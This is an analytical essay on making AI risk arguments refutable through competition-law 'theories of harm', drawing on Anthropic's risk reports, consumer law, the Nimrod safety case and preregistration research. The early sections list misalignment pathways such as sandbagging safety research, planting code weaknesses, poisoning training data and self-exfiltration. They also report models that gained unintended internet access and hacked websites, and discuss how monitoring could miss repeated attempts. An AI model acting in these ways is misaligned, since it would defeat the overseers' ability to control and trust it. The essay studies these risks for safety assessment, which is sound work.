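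| Pathway | A finding that would count strongly against it |
|---|---|
| Deliberately doing poor work across safety research | The AI model does equally well on matched tasks that have nothing to do with safety |
| Undermining particular safety research | Independent teams repeat a random sample of its results and get the same answers |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for future misaligned models to use | Reviewers reliably find similar weaknesses that testers have planted |
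| Corrupting the training data of future models | Models trained with and without its contributions behave alike |
| Copying itself out of the company and operating alone | The network cannot carry the model's files out before staff would notice |
| Running inside the company without permission | A full audit of the company's computers accounts for every running copy |
| Undermining research at other large AI developers | No other large developer relies on it for important research |
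| Undermining decisions in major governments | No major government relies on it for important decisions |

The last two are hard for Anthropic to investigate because the relevant facts are inside other organisations. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic expected major governments and other AI developers to use its model Claude Opus 4.6, but said it knew less about how they would use it than about how Anthropic itself would.

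Anthropic said it would consider this kind of harm very unlikely if AI models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and were used only where people closely review what they do. This condition is useful because someone could check it, but it applies to the threat as a whole, not to any one pathway. Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet it, and Anthropic was already using that model in some settings without a human operator.

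Its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) was more specific, stating how much reassurance different kinds of evidence gave about each pathway. The evidence on the model's abilities and behaviour was strongly reassuring about pathways that required long, reliable work without detection, but less so about harm from a single action. Readers could therefore see where the argument was weak, although a degree of reassurance is different from a test that a pathway could fail.

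By August, Anthropic's argument relied even less on examining individual pathways. The February report spent about ten pages going through them one by one, and the August report spent about two. Anthropic now relies mainly on eight claims about kinds of misalignment and the chance of catching them, and most of these claims apply to several pathways. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, says the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Critics can therefore focus on this claim, but refuting it would remove the reassurance about many pathways without showing that any of them leads to harm.

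The argument that Anthropic would catch a misaligned model depends partly on the assumption that the model would probably have to plan or try something many times before it succeeded. If monitors have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing each of ten attempts, the chance that they notice at least one is about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if all ten occur in an area that goes unmonitored, they miss them all. thezvi cites an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, all of which Anthropic discovered only in a later review. This is good evidence against treating missed attempts as independent.

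Anthropic also breaks risk into three factors: the probability of a kind of misalignment, the harm it would be expected to cause, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. This resembles the calculation for cyber attacks, but uses words such as "low" and "somewhat likely" instead of figures. Two readers can therefore agree with every sentence but estimate the risk differently. If one takes "unlikely" to mean 5 per cent and the other 20 per cent, and the word describes both the probability and the unprevented fraction, their estimates of the risk will differ 16-fold.

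Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, the company thought its claims still supported "very low" for the pathways it covers, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. That was cautious, but it means a critic can't derive the rating from the claims alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

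Anthropic also narrowed its definition of the threat during the year. The February version included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the August version excludes honest mistakes, as thezvi points out. A faulty update like the one behind the CrowdStrike outage could have counted under the February definition if an AI model had written it and it had made a later catastrophe more likely. Under the August definition, it would count only if the model had been misaligned. Competition authorities also narrow their theories of harm, but they may then pursue the excluded possibility separately.

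### Where the likeness to a theory of harm ends

Unlike theories of harm, threat models often lack a counterfactual, and where they have one, it may not be the one a decision-maker needs. Murray and colleagues compare against a world with little or no AI, which works well for measuring how much harm AI adds in total but is less useful for deciding whether to release one more model. If the ransom groups could already use a rival's model that raised yearly damage to £20 million, the new release would add £2.5 million, not £12.5 million. For loss of control over an AI system, there is no baseline level of harm without AI.

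Anthropic assesses both "marginal" risk, which is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and "absolute" risk, which is what the whole industry would create if every developer had similar models and practices. Marginal risk is closer to the counterfactual in merger control. Absolute risk matters because several developers could each truthfully say that they add little while together they double the damage. Stelling and colleagues have a similar concern that standards could fall across the industry if companies measure their own risk against their competitors'.

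Threat models also rarely address rival explanations as the Competition Commission did for prices below cost. Suppose an AI model does poor work on safety research. It may be holding back, or the research may be harder than its other work. If the research is harder, other AI models and people should struggle with it too. The model's work might improve on the same task without any mention of safety if it is holding back. An analyst who only describes how poor research could lead to catastrophe has no reason to compare these explanations.

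Threat models also don't usually have a set point at which someone must reject them. The CMA has to reach a decision on a merger and publish its reasons, so the companies and the public learn which theories failed. Anthropic's list of pathways has changed without any comparable procedure. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, counted nine pathways in the pilot report. There were eight in February 2026, then six in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covered only Claude Mythos Preview, and eight again by August. Readers need to know why a pathway was dropped, just as they do with the concerns that the CMA drops. Evidence may have refuted it, or Anthropic may have merged it with another or decided that it didn't apply to the model.

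The April update included a section on observations that could change the company's assessment, which is closer to stating a test in advance. But a company can raise or lower an overall rating without ruling out any particular pathway to harm.

Developers have good reason not to rule out a pathway to harm permanently because, unlike a merger, which is a single event, their AI models and what those models can reach keep changing. A developer could instead rule out a pathway for a particular model in a particular setting, and publish the evidence and the changes that would make it reconsider. For instance, it might rule out a model copying itself out of the company because the network is too slow to carry its files, then reconsider if engineers upgraded the network or found a way to make the files much smaller.

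## Has a similar form of argument been tried in other fields?

Anthropic did not design its pathways as theories of harm, but two earlier projects were more deliberate attempts at a similar form of argument. In one, three academics applied theories of harm from competition law to consumer law. In the other, after a fatal aircraft fire, a barrister told the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) to replace its safety cases with "risk cases".

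### Four ways to harm a consumer

Consumer law protects people from problems such as misleading advertising, unfair contracts and faulty goods, which can arise even in a competitive market. Siciliani first built models of consumer harm to help the Office of Fair Trading, one of the CMA's predecessors, decide which cases to pursue. With Riefa and Gamper, he turned them into a general account in *Consumer Theories of Harm* (2019). Esposito and Sibony knew of no earlier attempt at such an account.

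The book measures harm by consumer surplus, which is roughly what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus the price. It gives extra weight to vulnerable people's losses. Suppose a firm sells a subscription for £10 less than it costs to provide, then charges £40 for an unwanted renewal that one customer in four forgets to cancel. Compared with buying the subscription at cost, three customers gain £10 each and the fourth loses £30. The unweighted sum is zero, which counts as no harm. If the forgetful customer's loss counts double, the sum is a £30 loss, and evidence about the market can't show which weighting is right.

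The book then divides customers into naive and sophisticated, and traders into fair and unfair. It sorts the scenarios by whether the practice hurts only naive customers and whether fair traders have left the market. These distinctions matter because sophisticated customers and fair traders can protect everyone else. For example, if enough people read the small print and decide not to buy, a firm may improve its terms for all its customers.

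| Scenario | Customers | Traders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | Only naive customers are in the market | Only unfair traders | Pyramid schemes and fake prize draws |
| Lemon | Sophisticated customers may gradually leave | Fair traders may gradually leave | Used cars whose quality buyers can't check |
| Shock | Sophisticated customers stay and partly protect naive ones | Mostly unfair | Unfair terms in standard contracts |
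| Subsidy | Only naive customers lose, and sophisticated ones may gain | Mostly unfair, as in the shock scenario | Remedies that naive customers pay for but rarely use |

The two questions don't completely separate the scam from the subsidy. The difference is that sophisticated customers avoid a scam altogether, but they stay in a subsidy and may profit from other people's mistakes, as three of the four subscribers did.

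The lemon scenario takes its name from a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof. Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth £8,000 and half £4,000, and buyers can't tell which is which. They will pay no more than about £6,000, so the owners of good cars keep them. Once buyers realise that only bad cars are for sale, the price falls to £4,000. The harm therefore depends on how easily customers can check what they are told. They can see a car's colour before they buy it and learn about its reliability afterwards, but they may never find out whether a mechanic replaced a part.

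These scenarios give investigators specific things to look for. For instance, if firms dropped harsh terms as soon as a few careful customers objected, there would be little reason to intervene in a suspected shock.

Real cases can fit more than one scenario. In 2017 Jean-Claude Juncker, the president of the European Commission, complained that some companies sold lower-quality food in some EU countries under identical packaging, so that Slovaks got less fish in their fish fingers. Esposito and Sibony found features of both the scam and the subsidy in this practice, because it deceived shoppers in central and eastern Europe while western shoppers might benefit from the savings. They consider such mixtures normal, since the scenarios are building blocks. That is reasonable, but an investigator who can mix scenarios freely will always find some combination that fits. The theory becomes refutable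 only when the investigator commits to a claim that company accounts could contradict, such as "savings on Slovak fish fingers keep Austrian prices down".

It is unclear how much authorities have since used the four scenarios. Esposito and Sibony wrote in the year the book appeared, which was too early to judge. The models originated at the Office of Fair Trading, which suggests that staff there saw a need for them, but not that the models changed which cases the office pursued.

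### A circular definition of harm

In 2016 and 2017 the European Commission carried out a "fitness check" of EU consumer law, a review of whether the law still served its purpose. Esposito and Sibony searched more than 4,000 pages of studies and official documents from this review for a theory of harm. They expected to find one, because it is hard to judge whether a law protects people without saying what it should protect them from.

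They found that the review mostly treated harm as the result of traders breaking existing law, implicitly comparing what happened with a world in which everyone complied. This makes the test circular, because harm from a practice the law permits can't count, so the review can't reveal gaps in the law.

A 2017 study of consumer losses, which the review cited often, offered two other benchmarks. One was what the buyer could reasonably expect from a purchase. The other was an ideal market, free of both market failures and bad regulation. The table shows how all three benchmarks apply to an invented case and to a real rule that businesses considered obsolete.

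| Benchmark | A subscription that legally takes an hour on the telephone to cancel | A trader that fails to publish a required fax number for complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with existing law | No harm | Harm |
| Reasonable expectations | Harm, if people may expect to cancel as easily as they joined | No harm, if nobody expects to send a fax |
| Ideal market | Harm, if a better rule would do more good than it cost | No harm, and the rule itself may be wasteful |

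The expectations benchmark is less circular but can have the same problem. If the law determines which expectations are reasonable, someone still has to decide what the law should let people expect. The ideal-market benchmark avoids this but requires a complicated theory of the best possible rules.

The 2017 study also distinguished financial loss, lost time, psychological harm and damage to health. It estimated that consumers in six markets lost between €20.3 billion and €58.4 billion in 2015 after any compensation, but it did not put a monetary value on psychological harm. An authority can therefore produce a large and fairly detailed estimate of harm without explaining which market practices caused it. Esposito and Sibony found the review especially thin on causes. It mentioned consumers' weaknesses, such as poor information, but contained little about how firms exploit them.

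They think the Commission's priorities influenced the approach. The Commission wanted new laws on enforcement, including ways for consumers to seek compensation together, and a review that blamed harm on poor enforcement helped to justify those laws. They also note, following other scholars, that vagueness about a law's purpose can help governments with different views agree on it.

Institutional differences may explain more of the contrast between competition law and consumer law. EU courts test the Commission's theories of harm in competition cases. In consumer law, national authorities enforce the rules and the EU's Court of Justice mostly answers national judges' questions about what a directive means, so it has had little reason to demand an economic account of harm. Esposito and Sibony expected this to change as maximum fines rose and more companies went to court.

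They propose a theory based on empowerment, in which harm comes from practices and laws that disempower consumers. This avoids the circularity, because a law could itself be harmful. But "disempower" is so broad that two authorities could accept the definition and disagree about almost every case. The definition would need a list of specific mechanisms, which Siciliani, Riefa and Gamper tried to supply.

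AI developers could easily repeat the Commission's mistake. A company that treats a risk as acceptable whenever a model stays below the thresholds in its own policy has defined harm as a breach of that policy. If the policy has no threshold for large-scale fraud, for example, no test result will lead the company to identify fraud as a problem.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

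In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) summarised his findings on the fire, which started when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. Design decisions and modifications from the 1960s onwards had put fuel close to pipes at 400 degrees. The aircraft had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s without alarming anyone. The part of the fuselage where the fire began had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew couldn't reach it.

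A safety case that should have caught this was finished about 18 months before the accident. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with an MOD project team, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish".

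He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a fleet with a 3 per cent chance of such a fire each year would still have about a 40 per cent chance of going 30 years without one (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40). The aircraft were also getting older and flying more demanding missions, so their record was becoming a worse guide to their future safety.

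The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. It was signed off during a PowerPoint presentation. According to Haddon-Cave, 40 per cent of the risks were still open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

This last finding complicates the argument for a new format. A theory of harm for the Nimrod would have had four steps: fuel leaks, it reaches the pipe, it ignites, and nobody can put the fire out. Writing down the fourth might have drawn attention to the missing fire suppression. But people who approve a safety case with 40 per cent of its risks unresolved might also approve one with an unanswered theory of harm.

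### What Haddon-Cave meant by a risk case

Haddon-Cave found a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Several concerned bureaucracy: the documents were too long, consultants who had never seen the aircraft wrote them, and auditors checked the process rather than the substance. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints years earlier. Haddon-Cave also found that authors argued an aircraft was safe when they should have examined what might make it unsafe, which tended to make their conclusions self-fulfilling.

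He recommended that the MOD keep safety cases but make them shorter, bring them in-house and rename them "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. The regulator or the armed services would write each one, with a major role for front-line crews and engineers. He proposed defining a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable", the point beyond which reducing a risk would cost far more than it was worth.

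The risk case was therefore a reformed safety case. Its author still had to confirm that the risks were under control, and nobody had to argue that the aircraft was dangerous. In one respect the definition was weaker than the MOD's existing one, because it required "reasonable confirmation" rather than a structured argument supported by evidence.

The accident is also limited evidence against safety cases in general, because a disaster can show how a safety case fails without showing how often this happens. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that XV230 would not have been lost if the Nimrod's safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* complains that Nancy Leveson's critique gives too much space to this one failure, and says that published data from North Sea oil and gas do not support one of her criticisms.

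### Did the ministry reject it?

Feakins and colleagues say that the MOD reviewed risk cases and rejected them, but documents from the time are less clear. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. Haddon-Cave (2009), in a statement titled *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the decision and listed "a new approach to Safety Cases" among the reforms. He did not say which four recommendations the ministry had turned down or why.

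The name did not replace "safety case" in MOD guidance, although the guidance includes a section on what to do if the conclusion is that a system is not safe enough. The ministry may have accepted much of the substance but kept a term that its contractors and other British regulators already used. It may also have preferred a definition that required an argument. Both are guesses, and Feakins and colleagues don't give the ministry's reasons either.

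Haddon-Cave's criticisms were adopted more widely than his terminology. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees Britain's nuclear sites, lists the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors. Yet the problem had been known for well over a decade and still wasn't solved. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes another attempt to simplify its guidance, after a government taskforce called for a fundamental reset of how the industry develops safety cases.

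### The risk case returns in AI

Clymer and his co-authors revived the term "risk case" in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, they recommend that a regulator put an AI system "on trial" by reading a risk case by independent experts alongside the developer's safety case. They worry that a developer may leave out an important threat and that the regulator may not notice. The two sides would respond to each other several times and meet in person, somewhat like the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside experts question the evidence and vote. Regulators would fund expert teams so that the risk case received as much effort as the safety case.

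Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave designed risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This is historically correct, although he wanted to keep the concept underlying safety cases. Clymer and colleagues likewise report that he wanted to change safety cases into risk cases, and then make a different proposal of their own.

| | Conventional safety case | Haddon-Cave's risk case | Clymer and co-authors' risk case |
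|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The developer or operator, sometimes through consultants | The regulator or armed services, with crews and engineers | Independent experts |
| What it argues | The system is safe enough | The risks are as low as reasonably practicable | The system could cause a catastrophe in certain ways |
| How it relates to the safety case | | Replaces it | The regulator reads both |

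Because the two kinds of risk case are so different, the MOD's decision is weak evidence against using the second kind for AI. The MOD declined to rename its own safety documents, which did not test whether an independent opponent finds more faults. For the same reason, Clymer and his co-authors can't cite the Nimrod as evidence that their version works. Feakins and colleagues also complain, fairly, that the proposal is short on detail. It leaves out, for example, what a regulator should do when the risk case is plausible but unproven, and how the independent experts would get access to the model.

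The AI version is much closer to a theory of harm because someone other than the developer chooses the accusations. It differs from a counter-case, which attacks the developer's reasoning and doesn't have to show how anyone would get hurt.

### What a transfer would need

The consumer review suggests that people must agree on what counts as harm before they argue about a particular system, and that the definition must not depend on the rules under review. AI researchers have not agreed on a definition. Clymer and his co-authors count catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a goal that developers specified badly would then be a hazard only when a model pursuing it could cause billions of dollars in damage. They also point out that a narrow definition leaves out psychological harm from models that flatter their users. A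 regulator could reasonably adopt a narrow definition, but the developer should not choose it.

A theory of harm requires both agreement on the harm and an account of how it happens. Competition authorities could draw on decades of economics for that account, and Siciliani, Riefa and Gamper based their lemon scenario on a theory that was almost 50 years old. AI safety researchers have threat models but little experience to show which ones are right. Early theories of harm for AI would therefore have to be more tentative than those in merger control, and the people writing them would need to revise the accepted explanations as evidence came in from incidents and experiments.

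Someone must also be able to reject a bad argument. EU judges forced the Commission to improve its theories about mergers. In the consumer review, nobody had to accept or reject a theory of harm. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser and a formal sign-off, but neither stopped the flawed case from going through. A regulator adopting theories of harm for AI would need a rule for those left unanswered. It could, for example, refuse approval until the developer has dealt with each one or a named official has accepted the remaining risk in writing.

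The hardest condition to meet may be that the authors are both independent and well informed. Haddon-Cave wanted the people who used the aircraft to help write the risk case because they knew it best. At Kinloss, the people who could have described the leaks never got the chance to comment. Clymer and his co-authors want outsiders because a developer has reasons to overlook its own model's faults. An outside team could gain some of the insiders' knowledge by interviewing the engineers who train and monitor the model, provided the developer lets them speak freely.

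## Would a theory of harm make an AI risk argument easier to refute?

Independent experts would add little by making accusations that no evidence could count against. A theory of harm can prevent this, but how much it helps depends on the kind of claim it replaces.

### Three kinds of claim

No observation can refute the claim that a new AI model could somehow cause a disaster. Ruling out one route to disaster may leave others, and a disaster that hasn't happened yet still might. The developer may answer that no route leads from the model to severe harm. One counterexample would refute that answer, but no list of tests can establish it, because the list may omit a route that does lead to severe harm.

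These two claims contradict each other, so evidence refuting either would establish the other. Each side can ask the other for evidence that nobody could supply, which helps explain why arguments about AI risk stall.

A theory of harm is the narrower claim that a specific harm will occur through specific steps, and more often than it would without the model.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would establish it |
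|---|---|---|
| The model could cause a disaster somehow | No observation | One disaster |
| Harm H will arise by steps A, B and C, more often than without the model | Evidence that a necessary step fails, or that the model makes no difference | Evidence for each step and for the increase |
| No route leads from the model to severe harm | One such route | Only a check of every possible route |

Showing that a step fails refutes the theory only if the step is necessary. If thieves can't get through the back door, the theory that they will enter that way is wrong, but they may still climb through a window. The author therefore has to say which steps have no substitute.

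A theory of harm helps most with vague warnings. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise a well-known example, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that present training methods will produce AI systems with alien preferences, and that these systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and his co-authors, who founded an AI company and so have an interest in the outcome, want predictions about today's systems that could turn out false. They don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence, but they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

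Yudkowsky and Soares reply to part of this in advance. They say that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its aims because its developer trained it to sound friendly. They are right that an observation can't separate two theories that both predict it, but they then need another observation that does. They list misbehaviour that a theory of "alien drives" would predict, including models cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this misbehaviour looks human. Neither explanation rules out much, since people have done most of the bad things a model might do.

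Some critics go further and treat the lack of a test as a reason to dismiss the danger. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs such an argument by the investor Marc Andreessen, that claims of extinction from AI are unfounded speculation because they lack testable hypotheses. This conclusion is too strong if it means that there is no danger, since a warning that nobody can test may still be true. But the critics can fairly say that we can't use evidence to decide how worried to be until someone states the warning more precisely.

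The top claim of a safety case is often one that tests can't establish, such as "no route leads to severe harm". A theory of harm identifies a specific route, so the safety case can instead claim that "this route does not lead to severe harm, because reviewers catch 95 per cent of serious defects", which someone can check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly recommends that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

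### A theory of harm for a coding agent

A hypothetical company supplies appointment software to 2,000 clinics. Its programmers propose changes, reviewers check them, and the company sends the accepted ones to every clinic as updates. It now wants an AI coding agent to propose the changes. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the theory | What it says |
|---|---|
| Harm | A faulty update stops the software at more than 500 clinics for at least four hours |
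| People affected | Patients whose appointments and records the staff can't find |
| Mechanism | The agent proposes far more changes than people did, so reviewers spend less time on each and miss more serious defects, some of which spread widely before anyone stops them |
| Counterfactual | Programmers go on writing the changes, and the company checks and releases them as it does now |
| Evidence expected | At the new volume, reviewers miss about 20 per cent of defects that testers plant, up from 5 per cent |
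| Result that would end the theory | The expected number of widespread outages with the agent is no higher than without it |

The expected number of outages is the number of changes multiplied by the share with a serious defect, the share of those defects that reviewers miss, and the share of missed defects that spread widely. The last two columns show what happens if one part of the theory is wrong.

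| | Without the agent | With the agent, as the theory predicts | With the agent, if reviewers stay as good | With the agent and staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a year | 10,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Serious defects (1 in 1,000) | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Share that reviewers miss | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Defects missed | 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Share of these that spread widely | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
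| Widespread outages a year | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The theory predicts that outages will go from one a century to one every five years. If a trial shows that reviewers still miss only 5 per cent, the claim that overwork makes them miss more is wrong. Five times as many changes would still lead to five times as many expected outages, so the author should drop the claim about reviewers and keep a weaker theory about the volume of changes.

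Staged release means sending an update to a few clinics first and waiting for signs of trouble. If it cuts the share of missed defects that spread widely from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the expected number of outages returns to 0.01 a year and the theory fails.

The theory fails only against the counterfactual in the table, though. The company could also introduce staged release without the agent, which would reduce outages to 0.0005 a year, and adding the agent would still multiply that rate by 20. So the author needs to establish whether the company would have adopted staged release anyway. If so, staged release belongs in both scenarios and can't refute the theory.

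The calculation also shows how wrong any one figure would have to be for outages to return to 0.01 a year. If the other figures are as the theory predicts, reviewers would have to miss only 1 per cent of serious defects, or only one in 20,000 of the agent's changes would have to be seriously defective. Smaller improvements can combine to give the same result. For example, if reviewers miss 5 per cent, the share that spreads needs to fall only to 0.4 per cent.

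### Which tests could end it

Waiting for outages would be a poor test, because even if the theory is right and the true rate is 0.2 a year, the company has about a 55 per cent chance of going three years without one. Testing a single step is much quicker. Testers could plant 100 serious defects among the agent's changes, without telling the reviewers which they were, and agree beforehand to abandon the claim about reviewers if the reviewers missed ten or fewer. Reviewers whose true miss rate is 20 per cent would miss ten or fewer less than 1 per cent of the time, and those whose true rate is 5 per cent would miss more than ten only about 1 per cent of the time.

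The same percentage from a smaller trial would be much weaker evidence. Missing one defect out of 20 is also a 5 per cent miss rate, but reviewers whose true miss rate is 20 per cent would do at least that well about 7 per cent of the time.

The claim about staged release is harder to test because it concerns a much rarer event. The company would need to simulate about 3,000 faulty releases, and see none spread widely, to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of them do. At ten missed defects a year, ordinary use would take 300 years to produce that many. If reviewers had already shown that they miss only 5 per cent of defects, the company would only need to show that the share spreading widely was below 0.4 per cent, which takes about 750 simulations.

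Barrett and colleagues drafted a safety case for a similar situation. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent to write some of the software. The case's top claim has a target of 1 in 10,000, and the draft lists 18 reasons for doubt, nearly all unresolved. One is that nobody derived the target from anything. Another, which they rate as highly severe, is that the agent may act faster than people can respond, however visible its actions are. Barrett and colleagues therefore changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in the safety case and the controls.

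A theory of harm does not require deriving a target, because it compares the agent with what the company would do without the agent. This comparison is easier to defend than a target but less demanding. If one widespread outage a century was already too many, the software would not be safe enough even if the agent added none.

### Rescuing a failed theory

If the reviewers in the trial miss only four of the 100 defects, an author who still believes the theory could say that the reviewers were fresh and will tire within six months, that real defects are harder to spot than planted ones, or that the agent will do its damage by changing the release system. Any of these might be true, but if authors can always add another such explanation, they are back to claiming that something will go wrong somehow.

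Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee how easily developers could make language models behave in a friendly way, then maintaining that their theories had been compatible with this result all along. Whether or not the accusation is fair, it describes a real weakness of any argument whose author decides what the evidence means only after seeing it.

Revision should be allowed, because an early theory is usually wrong in some respect and competition authorities revise theirs all the time. The clinic theory's author could record that the first version failed and state the tiredness claim as a new theory with its own test, such as a second trial after six months that the theory passes only if reviewers miss more than ten defects. Each revision then counts against the author, and readers can see how many versions have failed.

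Before seeing the data, the author also needs to state which result would refute the argument. Scientists call this preregistration, and they do it by recording their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped document before they start. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have preregistered studies for long enough to show when preregistration works.

### Does preregistration work?

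*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which had registered its plans in advance, 57 per cent found a benefit on their main outcome. Only 8 per cent of the 25 later trials did, all of which had registered. Comparing two periods can't rule out other causes, such as newer drugs offering less improvement. But the paper also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a positive result on some other outcome related to heart disease, so nearly half could have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

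Psychologists have a stricter version called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis held up in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers. Some of the gap probably arose because journals turn down ordinary papers with negative results, or because researchers use registered reports for riskier ideas.

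Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples but no fewer positive results. One likely reason is that researchers don't keep to their plans. In an analysis of 92 published studies of electrical activity in the brain, reported in The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, only 15 had fully followed their registered plans. Changing the plan can also save a hypothesis that would otherwise have failed. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* links changes in a trial's main outcome after registration with statistically significant results.

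The best clue comes from economics, where the level of detail in a plan seems to make the difference. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials, looking for signs that researchers had adjusted their analysis until a result became statistically significant. Registration alone made no detectable difference, often because the registered document was too vague to constrain anyone, but trials with a detailed analysis plan showed fewer of these signs.

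Preregistration therefore seems to work when the plan is detailed and someone holds the researchers to it. For the clinic theory, "reviewers will do worse" would be too vague to constrain anyone. A useful plan would specify who chooses the 100 defects, how heavy the reviewers' workload is, who counts the misses, and what happens to the theory if there are ten misses and if there are eleven. A regulator could approve the plan and the consequences of each result before the trial begins, much as a journal does for a registered report.

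Rubin (2020) is more sceptical in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*. He argues that preregistration provides only "historical transparency", a record of what researchers once planned, and asks what that adds if they are open about their present methods and reasoning. It may add little in a field where everyone shares their data, but AI developers often keep theirs private. Proof that a developer chose the pass mark before seeing the score is more useful to an outsider who can't rerun the analysis.

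### Preregistering tests of AI

Gringras (2026) writes in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that preregistration is "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". He registered a plan for his own study, then scored six leading models more than 60,000 times on safety tests. For five of the study's exploratory findings, he checked whether the result would change if simple keyword matching, instead of an AI judge, decided whether a model had refused a request. Four would have changed, and some would have reversed. A developer that picked its scoring method after seeing both sets of results could often have chosen its conclusion.

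The study also contains a good example of an open revision. Gringras realised that some of the registered questions, which he had meant to test whether models flatter their users, did not test that. He added a suitable test in a dated addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison, so readers can see what changed and judge the reason.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that the low cost of AI experiments is a reason to preregister them, even though it also lets anyone who doubts a result run the test again. A researcher who can try another version for almost nothing can keep trying until one gives the desired answer, and readers will never see the rest. The paper recommends registering a whole set of models and prompts in advance, with a rule for combining the results. For a theory of harm, the rule might be to count the worst result in the set, because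 a real user might come across it.

The plan must also distinguish a failure to find harm from evidence that there is little or none. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that anyone claiming a model is safe show that its effect lies within preset limits, not just that the effect was statistically insignificant. It also proposes that national AI safety institutes keep confidential registers of planned studies and have independent experts review the methods before data collection starts. Confidentiality would suit dangerous subjects, where publishing the plan might help an attacker.

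A recent biology trial shows why such limits matter. One step in many threat models is that an AI model helps untrained people do biological work they could not otherwise do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices with a language model did 1.4 percentage points worse on the main outcome than novices with only the internet. The margin of error was wide enough to include a success rate 2.6 times as high with the language model, so the trial does not show that this step fails and would not have refuted a theory that predicted a doubling of the success rate.

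### The missing economics

AI risk researchers have nothing like the economics that competition authorities rely on. Jackson and colleagues point out that people who study cyber attacks at least share a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, but that no equivalent exists for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

This objection is serious for some theories of harm and weak for others. The clinic theory depends on how often reviewers miss defects and how far faulty updates spread, and the company can measure both without a general science of AI.

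People can also agree on useful conclusions while disagreeing about the underlying figures. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models on different assumptions and checking whether they rank the safeguards in the same order. In the clinic example, suppose one expert thinks one change in 1,000 is seriously defective and another thinks it is one in 100. Their forecasts of outages will differ tenfold. But if each expects the agent to introduce defects at the same rate as the programmers, both will conclude that the agent multiplies outages by 20. Both will also conclude that staged release, which cuts outages by a factor of 20, prevents more of them than keeping reviewers at their present standard, which cuts outages by a factor of four.

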